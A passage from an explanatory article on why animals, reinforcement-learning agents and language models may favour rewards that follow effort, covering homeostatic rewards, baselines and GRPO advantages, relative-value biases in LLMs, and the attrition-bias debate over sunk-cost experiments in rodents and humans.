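| 0.0001 | 5.6% | 35.6% | 7.2% | 19.6% |
| 0.0005 | 0.1% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 7.6% |

A higher penalty made the agent without the budget input more careful, but even at the highest penalty in the table, it spent almost twice as much as the agent with the input. A penalty discourages spending regardless of how much budget is left, whereas the budget input lets the agent save more as its budget runs down.

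An agent that can observe its budget may still develop the bias. Ours could attribute the difference in gains to colour rather than energy, since in training red always goes with 1 unit of energy and blue with 7. Trainers can break this link by varying the budget independently of the task. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* draws the starting budget separately from the task in each episode.

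Some networks also track energy internally. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) trained agents to find resources and avoid threats with limited energy, and found that their internal states carried information related to energy. A network like this has the information it needs to avoid the bias, but it might not use it when valuing an option.

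### Rewards for reducing a need

A trainer can make a standard agent store gains by changing its reward. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which takes its name from the body's regulation of its own condition, defines reward as the reduction of a drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

The drive D measures how far the agent is from its ideal internal state. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews this approach as an account of animal behaviour and a possible basis for autonomous robots.

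We can apply it to the corridors by treating a rise in prospects as a fall in drive. The agent then loses 2 going down the long corridor and gains 1.24 at the red door, for a total of −0.76. In the short corridor it loses 0.35 and gains 0.67, for a total of 0.32. At the entrances, the short corridor is better by 1.08, the same difference as before.

But if the episode ends at the door, the gain is the only reward still to come when the agent arrives. A standard temporal-difference agent that can't observe its energy will therefore value red at 1.24 and blue at 0.67. This definition of reward is enough to make the agent prefer red, without any unusual learning rule.

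The preference can be stronger if the episode continues. Without discounting, the rewards from any moment onward add up to the agent's final prospects minus its prospects at that moment. If the agent always ends with no energy, the total is 0 − 1 = −1 from its arrival at red and 0 − 2.65 = −2.65 from its arrival at blue. Red looks better by 1.65 because the agent's prospects were lower when it arrived there.

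Yoshida and Man (2025) trained deep PPO agents on such rewards in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, although not to test this preference. Each agent's drive was the square of the distance between its energy and an ideal level of 0. A meal added 0.1 to the agent's energy, and the reward was 100 times the fall in drive. Ignoring the small amount of energy used at each step, the reward is 11 for a meal that raises energy from −0.6 to −0.5, but only 3 for one that raises it from −0.2 to −0.1.

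The experiment tested whether an agent would feed a partner, and it did so only when the partner's need was part of its own drive. The agents could observe their own energy, so they could learn that a meal was worth more when they were depleted. *Neural networks with motivation* (2019) had earlier supplied this information by making the agent's current needs part of the value estimate.

The extra reward for a depleted agent comes from squaring the distance. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* instead uses the change in distance from a nutritional target. With a single nutrient, a meal that moves the agent 0.1 closer to the target would earn the same reward however depleted the agent was. So homeostatic reward doesn't always favour what the agent found when it was most depleted.

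An experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, November 2026) shows how the larger rewards and the losses before them cancel out. Its agents had three needs: to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Each need grew over time, and the drive was the sum of the needs' squares. Suppose a need grows by 1/40 per step after the agent satisfies it. Satisfying it again after 4 steps earns 0.01, while waiting 20 steps earns 0.25. But the agent has already lost 0.25 in reward as the need grew over those 20 steps, so it gains nothing by waiting.

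The total reward over an episode can never exceed the drive at the start, which was 0.75. Metoyer tested whether this limit would protect the agents from a shortcut, an action that reset all their needs to zero. The agents had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They did so in 71 of 80 runs without the shortcut but only 2 of 80 with it.

The agents failed even though solving the task still gave more reward. On each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, some successful route earned more than 0.75, the most an agent could earn without reaching the goal. With the shortcut available, the policies stayed close to random, so the agents seem to have failed to learn rather than found a more rewarding alternative. A penalty of 0.1 for each use of the shortcut restored success in every run.

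The experiment shows that a standard learner can do badly on a reward for reducing needs when the best policy would do well, but it doesn't show that the agents overvalued relief they had to work for. The agents could observe their needs, the shortcut took little effort, and Metoyer never offered them two equal options learned at different levels of need.

### Food first met when hungry

An agent can acquire the bias even if it knows exactly how depleted it is. van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia*, propose a model of brain structures that help animals select actions. Let m be the gap between an animal's ideal level of a nutrient and its present level, and let r be the size of a meal. The model takes half the square of the gap as the measure of need, so the benefit of the meal is:

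U = ½m² − ½(m − r)² = mr − ½r²

A meal of 0.2 is worth 0.38 to a hungry animal with m at 2, but only 0.02 to a nearly full one with m at 0.2.

The model learns two numbers, G and N, for each option. G should settle at r, the benefit that hunger (m) multiplies, and N should settle at ½r², the drawback of overeating. The animal expects a benefit of mG − N, compares this with the benefit it gets, and adjusts both numbers.

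If hunger varies between trials, the more exact of the two learning rules tested arrives at the correct numbers. But if the animal always meets an option at the same level of hunger, many pairs of numbers fit its experience equally well. Suppose G starts at 0.1 and N at 0, and neither can go below zero. A hungry animal expects 0.2 and gets 0.38, so G rises to 0.19. A nearly full animal expects 0.02 and gets 0.02, so G stays at 0.1.

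When this animal later chooses, it prefers the option it met when hungry, whether it is now hungry (0.38 against 0.20) or nearly full (0.038 against 0.02). The correct value of G is 0.2 for both options, so in this example the animal has valued the option it met when hungry almost correctly and undervalued the other.

van Swieten and Bogacz also simulated an experiment with 11 fish in a Y-shaped maze. The fish learned that one arm provided food when they were hungry and that the other did so when they were nearly full. Both the real and the simulated fish preferred the arm from the hungry trials, whatever their hunger during the test. This agrees with the conclusion of Kacelnik and colleagues that preference depends on the animal's state when it learns about an option, and that its state at the time of choice makes no difference.

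The simulation includes hunger but not work. It could explain why the starlings preferred the option that followed more flying only if flying increased need in the model, and van Swieten and Bogacz leave fatigue for later versions.

They also point out that ordinary Q-learning could learn the same benefits if hunger were part of the state, but it would take longer. Such an agent would keep a separate estimate for each level of hunger, so it would have no learned value for an option at a level it had never experienced. Its first choices in the test would then depend on its starting estimates, which needn't favour the option it met when hungry.

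### Whether the bias helps animals survive

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston argued in 2012 that, in a changing and uncertain environment, natural selection could favour storing gains even if doing so leads to mistakes.

An example, which is not their model, shows how it could help. Suppose good and bad times are equally common. One food source yields a meal on 80% of visits in good times and 20% in bad times, while another yields a meal on 50% of visits in both. An animal that averages its successes rates the two sources equally. But suppose a meal is worth 1 in good times, when the animal is well fed, and 3 in bad times, when it is hungry. The average gain per visit is then 0.7 from the first source and 1.0 from the steady one. An animal that remembers how much it gained will choose the steady source, which is more likely to keep it alive.

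Halpern and Seeman replied in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (2016) that an arguably much simpler mechanism, based on the limits of what an animal can compute, performs better in the environment McNamara and colleagues described.

A similar objection applies to the example of the two food sources, because an animal with a fixed preference for steady sources would do just as well without remembering any gains. Such objections weaken the case that evolution selected state-dependent valuation for its benefits, but they don't show that animals value options in some other way.

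Later work by some of the same biologists supports a different use of internal state. In *Trust your gut*, Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018) modelled animals that had to decide how intensively to search for food when conditions alternated between good and bad. One strategy used all the animal's past experience to calculate the probability that conditions were good. Another relied only on current energy reserves, which tend to rise in good times and fall in bad ones.

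Over 2,000 time steps, the two strategies' survival rates differed by less than 1 percentage point in most of the conditions tested, and by 0.04 points with the standard settings. The full calculation clearly did better mainly when conditions changed fairly often and good and bad times differed greatly. The animal's reserves worked as a memory of recent conditions, so it had little need for a more elaborate memory. But the reserve-based strategy depends on the animal's energy when it decides, whereas the starlings' preference depended on their state when they had learned about each option.

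## Rewards measured against a moving standard

State-dependent valuation makes a reward look larger to an agent in need. A reward might also look larger just because what came before it was bad. Zentall has suggested that this kind of contrast explains why animals prefer outcomes that follow hard work. Many training methods also compare rewards with a standard instead of using their raw values. If a corridor's penalties lower that standard, the reward at the end will look better.

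### A baseline for each state

The most common standard, or baseline, is the value of the agent's current state, as in the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

For an agent that always walks forward, entering the long corridor has a Q-value of 0.2 and the entrance has a value of 0.2, so the advantage is zero. In the short corridor, both numbers are 0.8 and the advantage is again zero. The corridor's cost lowers the Q-value and the entrance's value equally, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

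The cost of the corridor also has no effect on the advantages near the door. Suppose an agent on the last square opens the door half the time and otherwise waits for a step, losing 0.1. The square is then worth 0.8, opening the door is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth 0.7. The advantages are 0.1 and −0.1, whichever corridor the agent came through. In the test room, both doors and the room itself are worth 0.9, so neither door has an advantage over the other. A correct baseline for each state therefore creates no preference for red.

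### A standard that falls during the walk

The result changes if the standard is a running average of recent rewards. After each reward r, the agent moves its average r̄ by a fraction β of the difference:

r̄ ← r̄ + β(r − r̄)

Suppose β is 0.2, the average starts each episode at zero, and the prize arrives as a separate reward after the last step penalty. The average is −0.083 after 8 penalties of 0.1 and −0.036 after 2. The same prize of 1 therefore counts as 1.083 at the red door and 1.036 at the blue one. An agent that learns from these adjusted rewards will prefer red, as the starlings did.

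The bias is small. At 0.047, it is less than half of one step's penalty, so moving the red door back by a single step would reverse the preference. It also depends on how quickly the average moves:

| Update rate β | Average after 8 penalties | Average after 2 penalties | Bias towards red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.008 | −0.002 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | −0.034 | −0.010 | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | −0.083 | −0.036 | 0.047 |
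| 0.5 | −0.100 | −0.075 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | −0.100 | −0.099 | 0.001 |

A slow average barely changes in either corridor, while a fast one has already fallen to its lowest level after two steps. The bias is largest in between, at a rate of about 0.2, so the example is close to the worst case for these corridors.

The difference can be larger if the average carries over between episodes. The last prize then keeps the average high at the start of the next walk, and it has more time to fall in the long corridor. With the corridors in random order and β still at 0.2, the prize registers on average as 1.045 at the red door and 0.892 at the blue one, a difference of 0.15. Most of this comes from the passage of time, since the difference would still be 0.14 without any step penalty. That doesn't fit the starlings' indifference to waiting.

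A moving average and leakage between similar states in a neural network predict opposite preferences, whether steps carry a penalty or earn a reward. If every step earned a net reward of 0.1 and the average started at zero, the average would rise during the walk. The prize would then register as 0.917 at red and 0.964 at blue, so the agent would prefer blue, whereas leakage would favour red. When steps carry a penalty, the moving average favours red and leakage favours blue.

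### Reward centring

Some trainers do subtract a running average from every reward. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, studied this method for tasks that continue indefinitely. The temporal-difference discrepancy becomes:

δ = r − r̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

The purpose is to remove a large number shared by all the values. In one of their examples, an agent moves around a loop of three states and earns 3 on one of the moves, an average of 1 per step. With γ at 0.99, the states are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the shared 100 leaves 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, which are much easier to learn accurately.

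The standard here is a single average for the whole task, so it needn't affect choices even when it is wrong. With γ at 0.99, a constant error of 0.1 in the average shifts every value by 10 but leaves the differences between values unchanged. A corridor's cost can affect those differences only while the average is changing, and only slightly if it changes slowly. At an update rate of 0.001, the bias towards red would be about 0.001.

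Naik and colleagues also propose a version that updates the average from δ instead of the reward. In this version, the bias should disappear once the agent has learned the corridors. Its predictions then include each penalty, so δ is close to zero and the average no longer falls on the way to the door.

In a queueing task with γ = 0.999, the learned values checked had a magnitude of about 1,434 without reward centring and 0.51 with it. Centring also improved performance. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that centring improved average performance on simulated robots and Atari games. These experiments measured how well agents learned, but didn't offer them equal options reached at different costs.

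Centring can cause a different problem in tasks that end. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The average reward is also −1, so centring makes every reward zero and the agent has no reason to reach the goal quickly. In our corridors, the average reward is 0.1 per step if the agent walks each corridor equally often. Subtracting a fixed 0.1 has the same effect as doubling the step penalty, so the agent still has no preference between the doors.

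### Normalised returns and learned critics

Return normalisation usually subtracts the mean of many returns from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation. If the trainer uses the same mean and standard deviation for both corridors, the returns stay in the same order.

Keeping a separate mean and standard deviation for each corridor would create a much larger bias than the running average does. A trainer might do this when one agent learns several tasks with rewards of different sizes. In the long corridor, which leads to the red door, the squares' returns average 0.55, so the last square's 0.9 is 0.35 above the mean. In the short corridor, which leads to the blue door, the average is 0.85, so the last square is only 0.05 above it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviations, 0.23 and 0.05, gives the last square a score of 1.53 before the red door and 1.00 before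 the blue one. An agent that compared these scores directly would prefer red. Converting them back to the original scale first would remove the bias.

A learned critic can supply the state-specific baseline, and the corridor's cost cancels if the critic is accurate. But suppose aliasing causes the critic to value the last red square at 0.2 and the last blue square at 0.8. Opening the door then has an apparent advantage of 0.7 at red and only 0.1 at blue.

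Despite the apparent bias towards red, opening is better than waiting by 0.2 at both doors, because the low baseline raises the score for waiting as well. Waiting scores 0.5 at the red door and −0.1 at the blue door. If the agent learns from full returns, a baseline that doesn't depend on the action doesn't change the average policy update, though this low one makes individual updates noisier. If the agent instead bootstraps from the faulty critic, the critic's errors can also change the average update.

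### Scoring answers against each other

Trainers of language models often do without a critic. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the average reward of this group serves as the baseline. With a cost of λ per token, an answer of L tokens gets:

R = c − λL

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose λ is 0.0005 and the model writes four answers:

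| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Correct | 800 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Wrong | 200 | −0.10 | −0.67 |
| Wrong | 800 | −0.40 | −1.25 |

Extra tokens lower an answer's reward, so a correct answer gets a lower advantage when it takes a longer route. But if every answer in the group needed another 2,000 tokens of preparation, each reward would fall by 1 and so would the mean, leaving the advantages unchanged. Work that a prompt requires of every answer therefore doesn't make its correct answers look better or worse.

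Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate differences in length. Suppose all four answers are correct and have 400, 500, 600 and 700 tokens. Their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whatever the size of λ, because the division cancels it. The shortest answer is then reinforced more strongly than the best answer in the mixed group, even though these four answers differ only in length. Software often adds a small constant to the divisor, so a very small λ would have less effect.

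*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that leaving out this division improved models' scores for expressing uncertainty faithfully by 0.06 on average. It cites earlier work showing that the division gives some questions too much weight depending on their difficulty.

Difficulty could produce what looks like a preference for effort. With no token penalty, a correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only correct one out of eight, but 0.38 if seven of the eight are correct. When hard prompts also take more tokens, the largest scores will tend to go to answers that follow long work. But those scores are high because success is rare, not because the answers used more tokens. The seven failures at −0.38 also balance the one success at 2.65, so the high score doesn't mean that the model has come to value the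 answer itself more.

Past costs do affect the score for a later choice in one way. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains that this kind of training usually treats a whole response as one action and gives it one learning signal. The last token of a long answer therefore shares the penalty for all the tokens before it, even though it didn't cause them. Over many samples this should roughly average out, because the earlier tokens are the same whichever token comes next. In a small sample, the shared penalty adds noise, and its immediate effect is to reinforce the end of a long answer less.

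### Options that never met in training

With all these methods, an agent can learn which action is best in a given situation without learning how to compare actions from different situations. On the last square of each corridor, the agent learns to open the door rather than wait. This training doesn't determine how strongly it should favour the red door over the blue one when they appear together. If the policy has no separate estimate of each door's value, its choice depends on how the network generalises.

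Suppose one pair of options pays $15 and $18, and another pays $21 and $24. The $18 option scores 1.5 relative to its pair's average, and the $21 option scores −1.5 relative to its own. These scores lead to the right choice within each pair, but an agent that uses them to choose between $18 and $21 will wrongly take $18.

Reward models, which many developers use to train language models on human preferences, have the same limitation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes how trainers infer rewards from pairwise comparisons, assuming that the difference between two responses' rewards determines how often people prefer one to the other. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt would not change the predicted preferences among those responses. So if people only compare responses to the same prompt, the comparisons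 alone can't show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

### Relative value in people and rats

People make the same kind of mistake. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) had 60 people learn about symbols that appeared in fixed pairs. In one pair, one symbol paid €1 75% of the time and the other paid it 25% of the time. Another pair paid 10 cents with the same probabilities. Two more pairs involved losses of the same sizes. Afterwards, the participants chose between symbols from different pairs without seeing the results.

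The better 10-cent symbol was worth 7.5 cents on average, and the worse €1 symbol was worth 25 cents. Yet across the final test, people chose the first 71% of the times it appeared and the second 41%. They also tended to choose the less valuable symbol when such symbols were paired directly.

Bavard and colleagues explain this with two adjustments. Range adaptation divides each outcome by the size of the outcomes in its pair, so 10 cents in a small-money pair counts as much as €1 in a large-money pair. A reference point shifts the scale, so avoiding a loss counts as a gain when losses are normal. The model that fitted best mixed these relative values with the actual amounts. By our calculation, the model values the 7.5-cent symbol above the 25-cent one once the relative values have more than about 26% of the weight.

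*The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* describes later experiments that varied both the number of options and the range of outcomes. The results favoured adjusting values to the range over dividing them by the total value on offer. INCIA's *Humans and Rats* (2026) summarises a study in which both species preferred an option that had been the better of its pair to one that had been the worse of a richer pair, even though the second was rewarded more often. The model that best explained their choices compared each outcome with the average reward in its context.

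Of these ideas, the reference point comes closest to explaining the starlings' preference, since a run of losses makes a neutral outcome count as good. But the participants and rats learned about better and worse alternatives, not the same reward after more and less work. To explain the starlings' preference this way, we would have to assume that flying lowers the reference point for the food that follows and waiting doesn't.

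### Relative value in language models

*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) reports the same bias in GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B. The researchers described eight slot machines to the models, in four pairs with average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. The models saw each pair five times, then had to choose between machines from different pairs. Every prompt contained the full record of payoffs, so the models didn't need to remember them.

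The most revealing choices were between the better machine of one pair and the worse machine of the next, such as $18 against $21. The table shows how often each model chose the higher payoff in three choices of this kind, over 30 runs:

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain record of payoffs | 13–17% | 47–53% |
| Estimate each payoff before choosing | 80–100% | 80–93% |
| Record states the difference within each pair | 3% | 10–17% |
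| Each payoff on a separate line | 80–87% | 43–53% |

When the differences were stated explicitly in the record, Llama-2-70B even chose the $18 machine over the $33 machine in 24 of 30 runs. Asking for an estimate first almost removed the bias in both models, so they could work out the actual values but didn't reliably use them.

*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) extended the test to five tasks and four models, in experiments run in March and April 2024. Spelling out the comparisons raised accuracy within the original pairs from 74.6% to 81.5%, but lowered accuracy in the final test from 77.1% to 73.4%. The models showed a significant bias in four of the five tasks with these comparisons, and in two with a plain record.

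A version of GPT-4 was the most accurate model in the final test but had the strongest bias. In a simpler task with only two pairs, it chose $21 over $18 once in 57 attempts. Hayes and colleagues also found the bias in Gemma-7B, a model trained only to predict text, so training on human feedback or with penalties for token use can't be the whole explanation. The slot machines were free to play, so the experiments tested relative value but not the effect of past effort.

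Nobody seems to have repeated this test on newer models, but related experiments give mixed results. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles, either stating the odds or listing 20 or 100 past payoffs. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much as an agent maximising its expected payoff would, and their choices changed only moderately when they had to infer the odds from past payoffs. Conversational models were less consistent, and their choices changed far more. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key difference. Newer reasoning models might therefore calculate the actual payoffs in the slot-machine task too, but this experiment didn't test whether they can compare options they learned about in separate pairs.

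*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that context still affects newer models when they choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure as when it suggested a practical purchase. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect. The strongest cue presented the purchase as a treat after the buyer had earned a small reward. It raised the share of premium choices by 248% compared with a prompt that described an ordinary purchase with the same products and prices.

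## Telling a learned bias from an apparent one

A group of agents can seem to persist because of sunk costs even if every agent ignores those costs. Suppose many agents walk the same corridor and can quit at any step. Half of them always finish, and the other half quit with probability 0.5 at each step, however far they have walked.

If an experimenter places a fresh group one step from the door, 75% of the agents finish. Half of the group always finishes, and the other half, which sometimes quits, finishes 50% of the time from there. Among agents that have walked two steps to reach the same square, 90% finish (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). Only a quarter of the agents that sometimes quit get that far, so they make up 20% of this group instead of 50%.

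| Steps already survived | Share of the group that always finishes | Share that completes the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 94% | 97% |

The remaining cost and reward are the same in every row. The finishing rate rises only because the agents prone to quitting have already left, which statisticians call attrition bias.

Studying one agent at a time doesn't necessarily help, because a single agent that is persistent in half its episodes and liable to quit in the rest will produce the same figures. A trained network could vary like this if its memory differs from one episode to the next. The apparent bias disappears if the experimenter locks the exit for the first two steps, because every agent then reaches the last square and 75% finish, as in the fresh group.

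### Waiting for food and videos

Researchers disagree about whether attrition explains the results of a 2018 study by Brian Sweis and colleagues at the University of Minnesota, who tested mice, rats and humans on versions of the same task. *Sticking with the wrong choice* (Barbour, 2018) describes the task. The rodents had an hour to collect food from four "restaurants" in a maze. When an animal entered a restaurant, a tone indicated how long it would have to wait for food, between 1 and 30 seconds. The countdown began only when the animal moved from an offer zone into a wait zone, and it could still leave during the countdown. Human participants had 30 minutes in which to collect short videos, and a download bar showed each wait instead of a tone.

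Once the countdown had begun, all three species were less likely to quit the longer they had waited, even when the time left was the same. For example, an animal that had waited 15 seconds of a 25-second delay was more likely to stay than one that had waited 5 seconds of a 15-second delay, although both had 10 seconds left. Time spent in the offer zone had no such effect, even though it used up the same hour.

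In the same study, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Both Mice and Men Struggle to Abandon Their Best-Laid Plans*, people gave more five-star ratings to videos they had waited longer for, and rodents lingered longer after eating food that had taken longer to arrive. This looks like the starlings' preference, but it could also arise because people accept long waits only for the videos they most want to see.

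### The attrition objection

Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, argue that the apparent effect of sunk costs on quitting could be attrition bias. In their example, an economist joins a long queue for coffee only on mornings when she especially wants it, and leaves if her motivation drops far enough. If we look only at the mornings when she has already waited a long time, we select the ones when she was most motivated. She will usually stay to the end on those mornings, even if she ignores the time she has spent.

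Their model gives each simulated animal a willingness to wait, W, measured in seconds. For an offer of O seconds, the rules are:

W₀ = 18 + random noise

Accept if W₀ > O

After t seconds, quit if W < O − t

The initial noise has a standard deviation of 5 seconds. During the wait, W also drifts randomly, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds for each second that passes. The quitting rule compares the animal's current willingness with the time left and doesn't use the time already spent.

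The acceptance rule selects for willingness to wait, and longer offers select more strongly. The simulated animals accept 73% of 15-second offers, and their average willingness when they do is 20.3 seconds. They accept only 8% of 25-second offers, with an average willingness of 27.3 seconds. When 10 seconds remain, animals quit if their willingness is below 10 seconds, whichever offer they took, but those that took the longer offer started much further above that threshold. In a million simulated trials, Ott and colleagues reproduced the pattern from the 2018 study.

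### The original researchers' reply

Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022), in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*, agree that the model shows the effect but dispute the cause. When they made the simulated animal accept every offer, the selection for high initial willingness weakened, but the effect was at least as strong as before. Across 36 combinations of noise settings, they found no linear relationship between the strength of this selection and the size of the effect.

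They trace the effect to two features of the quitting rule. The threshold for quitting falls by one second every second, and willingness can drift upward without limit. Both make an animal less likely to quit the longer it has waited, which Redish and colleagues count as sensitivity to sunk costs. When they both held the threshold constant and capped willingness, the effect disappeared.

This shows that selection at the moment of acceptance isn't necessary, but it doesn't show that the simulated animals take account of how long they have already waited. Ott and colleagues had already pointed out that attrition continues during the wait, because animals whose willingness drifts downward leave and those whose willingness drifts upward remain. Redish and colleagues missed this because they measured attrition only in initial willingness. The falling threshold is the time left. In Ott and colleagues'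 model, two animals with the same current willingness and the same time left are equally likely to stay, whether they have waited 5 seconds or 15, so neither shows sunk-cost persistence by the standard of forward value.

The reply's comparison with real animals is a stronger argument. Redish and colleagues estimated the initial noise for each of 208 mice and for several groups of rats, then checked whether the model could match their behaviour. The model could produce a similar sunk-cost effect only if it mispredicted how quickly the chance of staying fell as the remaining wait grew. That result counts against this model, but almost any fluctuation in motivation can cause attrition, so attrition could still explain part of the effect.

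Other versions of the task don't settle the matter. In *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*, Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish (2021) asked some online participants to click a button whenever it changed shade during the wait. The sunk-cost effect appeared in the ordinary version but not in this one, which suggests that it depends on attention to the delay. Ott and colleagues reply that participants with the button quit on fewer than 4% of the low-value offers they had accepted. If almost nobody quits, attrition has little effect, but real sunk-cost persistence would also be hard to detect. The same problem affects *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, where people in virtual versions of the task quit on only 0.7% of the trials they had accepted.

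*Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex* reports that mice first trained with delays of 1 to 15 seconds became sensitive to time spent only after the range widened to 30 seconds. This could be because, as Redish and colleagues found, the effect occurs mainly when animals have accepted a wait longer than their usual limit. Attrition could also explain it, since short offers cause little selection and the effect in the model is likewise concentrated in bad deals.

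### Changing the offer during the wait

Ott and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate the explanations better. At a random moment during the wait, the experimenter replaces the remaining delay with a new one drawn at random. Because the new delay is unrelated to the offer the animal accepted, the experimenter can compare animals that face the same new delay after different amounts of waiting.

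They simulated this task with two kinds of agent. The apparent effect disappeared for agents that ignored past waiting, but remained for agents with a real bias, whose willingness to wait rose by one second for every second they had already waited.

The simulation assumes that the animal decides afresh how long it is willing to wait when it gets the new offer. A real animal that was unusually hungry before the new offer would probably still be hungry after it, so the animals that had waited longest could still be the most motivated. Ott and colleagues also suggest leaving out the original offer and announcing the delay only after a random wait. This would remove the selection completely if the animals couldn't leave before the announcement.

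The earlier pigeon experiment with the 30-peck and 10-peck colours comes close to this. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* reports that the experimenters chose how many pecks the birds made before being offered the switch. Because the birds couldn't leave before then, the attrition objection applies less to their persistence than to data on voluntary quitting.

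### What a fair test holds equal

The agents in a fair test of sunk-cost persistence can have different pasts, but five things have to match:

| What must be equal | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Remaining cost | An agent nearer the door has a better reason to continue |
| Remaining reward | A larger prize, or a worse exit, justifies staying |
| Information about the prize | A high past cost may be evidence that the prize is good |
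| Current budget | An agent that has spent more may be unable to afford the alternative |
| Mix of agents and memory states | The agents most likely to quit may already have left |

The restaurant task matches the time left and the type of food but not the animals' motivation, because the experimenters can't observe motivation and the animals decide which waits to accept.

Random assignment can match the mix of agents on average, as long as none can leave before the test, but it doesn't guarantee the other conditions. For example, an agent sent down the long corridor may still arrive with less energy, or may have learned something about the prize on the way.

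### Copies, restored states and swapped memories

With artificial agents, experimenters can match all five conditions exactly. They can copy a trained network so that the same agent experiences both histories. One copy walks six steps of the long corridor with the exit locked, while the other starts where that walk ends. The simulator then puts both copies in the same external state, including the remaining budget, and opens an exit worth 0.85. Continuing is worth 0.8, so both copies should leave.

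If the agent has no memory and its weights are fixed, the copies must choose with the same probabilities because they receive the same input, so the agent can't show sunk-cost persistence in this test. The probabilities can differ only if something records the past, such as a step counter in the observations, a change in the weights during the walk, or the contents of a recurrent memory.

Swapping memories can identify the last of these. The experimenter gives the memory from the six-step walk to the copy that started near the door, and the fresh memory to the copy that walked. If the reluctance to quit moves with the memory, the memory is causing it.

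Researchers have already transferred memories between agents for another purpose. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes agents that found their way to a goal without vision. The researchers gave one agent's final memory to a second agent of the same design, which then started the same route. The second agent navigated more efficiently, which showed that the memory contained useful information about the surroundings.

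A successful swap wouldn't by itself prove a bias, because the memory might also contain a signal about the prize. To rule this out, both memories should come from walks in which the agent saw the same signal. For example, the experimenter could take them from the 8-step and 20-step corridors when three steps remain in each. Clearing the memory is a cruder test because it removes useful information along with any record of past costs, and it may put the network in a state it never encountered in training.

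Each manipulation answers a different question:

| Manipulation | Question |
|---|---|
| Copy one agent into two histories | Does the past matter when the agent is the same? |
| Restore the same external state | Does the difference remain when the future is the same? |
| Swap memories | Does the memory carry the difference? |
| Clear the memory | Does the difference depend on anything the agent remembers from this episode? |
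| Read the value estimates | Does the agent overestimate the value of continuing? |

None of the memory tests would remove a preference for red doors that the agent learned in training, because that preference would be stored in the weights. To test for such a preference, experimenters need to copy the agent before training and train the copies on different experiences.

Value estimates help to show how a bias works. If the copy that walked six steps estimates the value of continuing at 0.9 when the correct value is 0.8, it overvalues the rest of the corridor. If it correctly estimates 0.8 and still refuses the exit, the bias is in how it chooses actions. However, in an agent with a separate actor and critic, the critic's estimate may play no part in the choice of action. Experimenters can also read the probability of quitting directly from many policies, so they don't need thousands of trials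 to detect a small difference.

LEAST, the stopping rule described earlier, shows that reading value estimates at every step is practical. It has to handle attrition too, because an episode it stops early has no Q-values for later steps. Liu and colleagues fill these gaps with the lowest values stored for those steps. Without some such correction, the later thresholds would be based only on episodes promising enough to continue, and would probably be too high.

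### Persistence as a single number

If a fair test finds persistence, experimenters need to measure its size. In *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2021) assume that quitting feels like losing λ times the amount already spent. An agent ignores past spending when λ is 0, while at a λ of 1, quitting after spending $3 feels like losing another $3.

They illustrate this with a slot machine that pays $10 with probability 1/3. The first play costs $3 and the second $4. An unbiased agent plays once, for an expected gain of $0.33, and stops if it loses, because the second play has an expected loss of $0.67. An agent with λ = 1/3 that has lost $3 counts quitting as a $1 loss, so it plays again. Over the whole game, it loses $0.11 on average.

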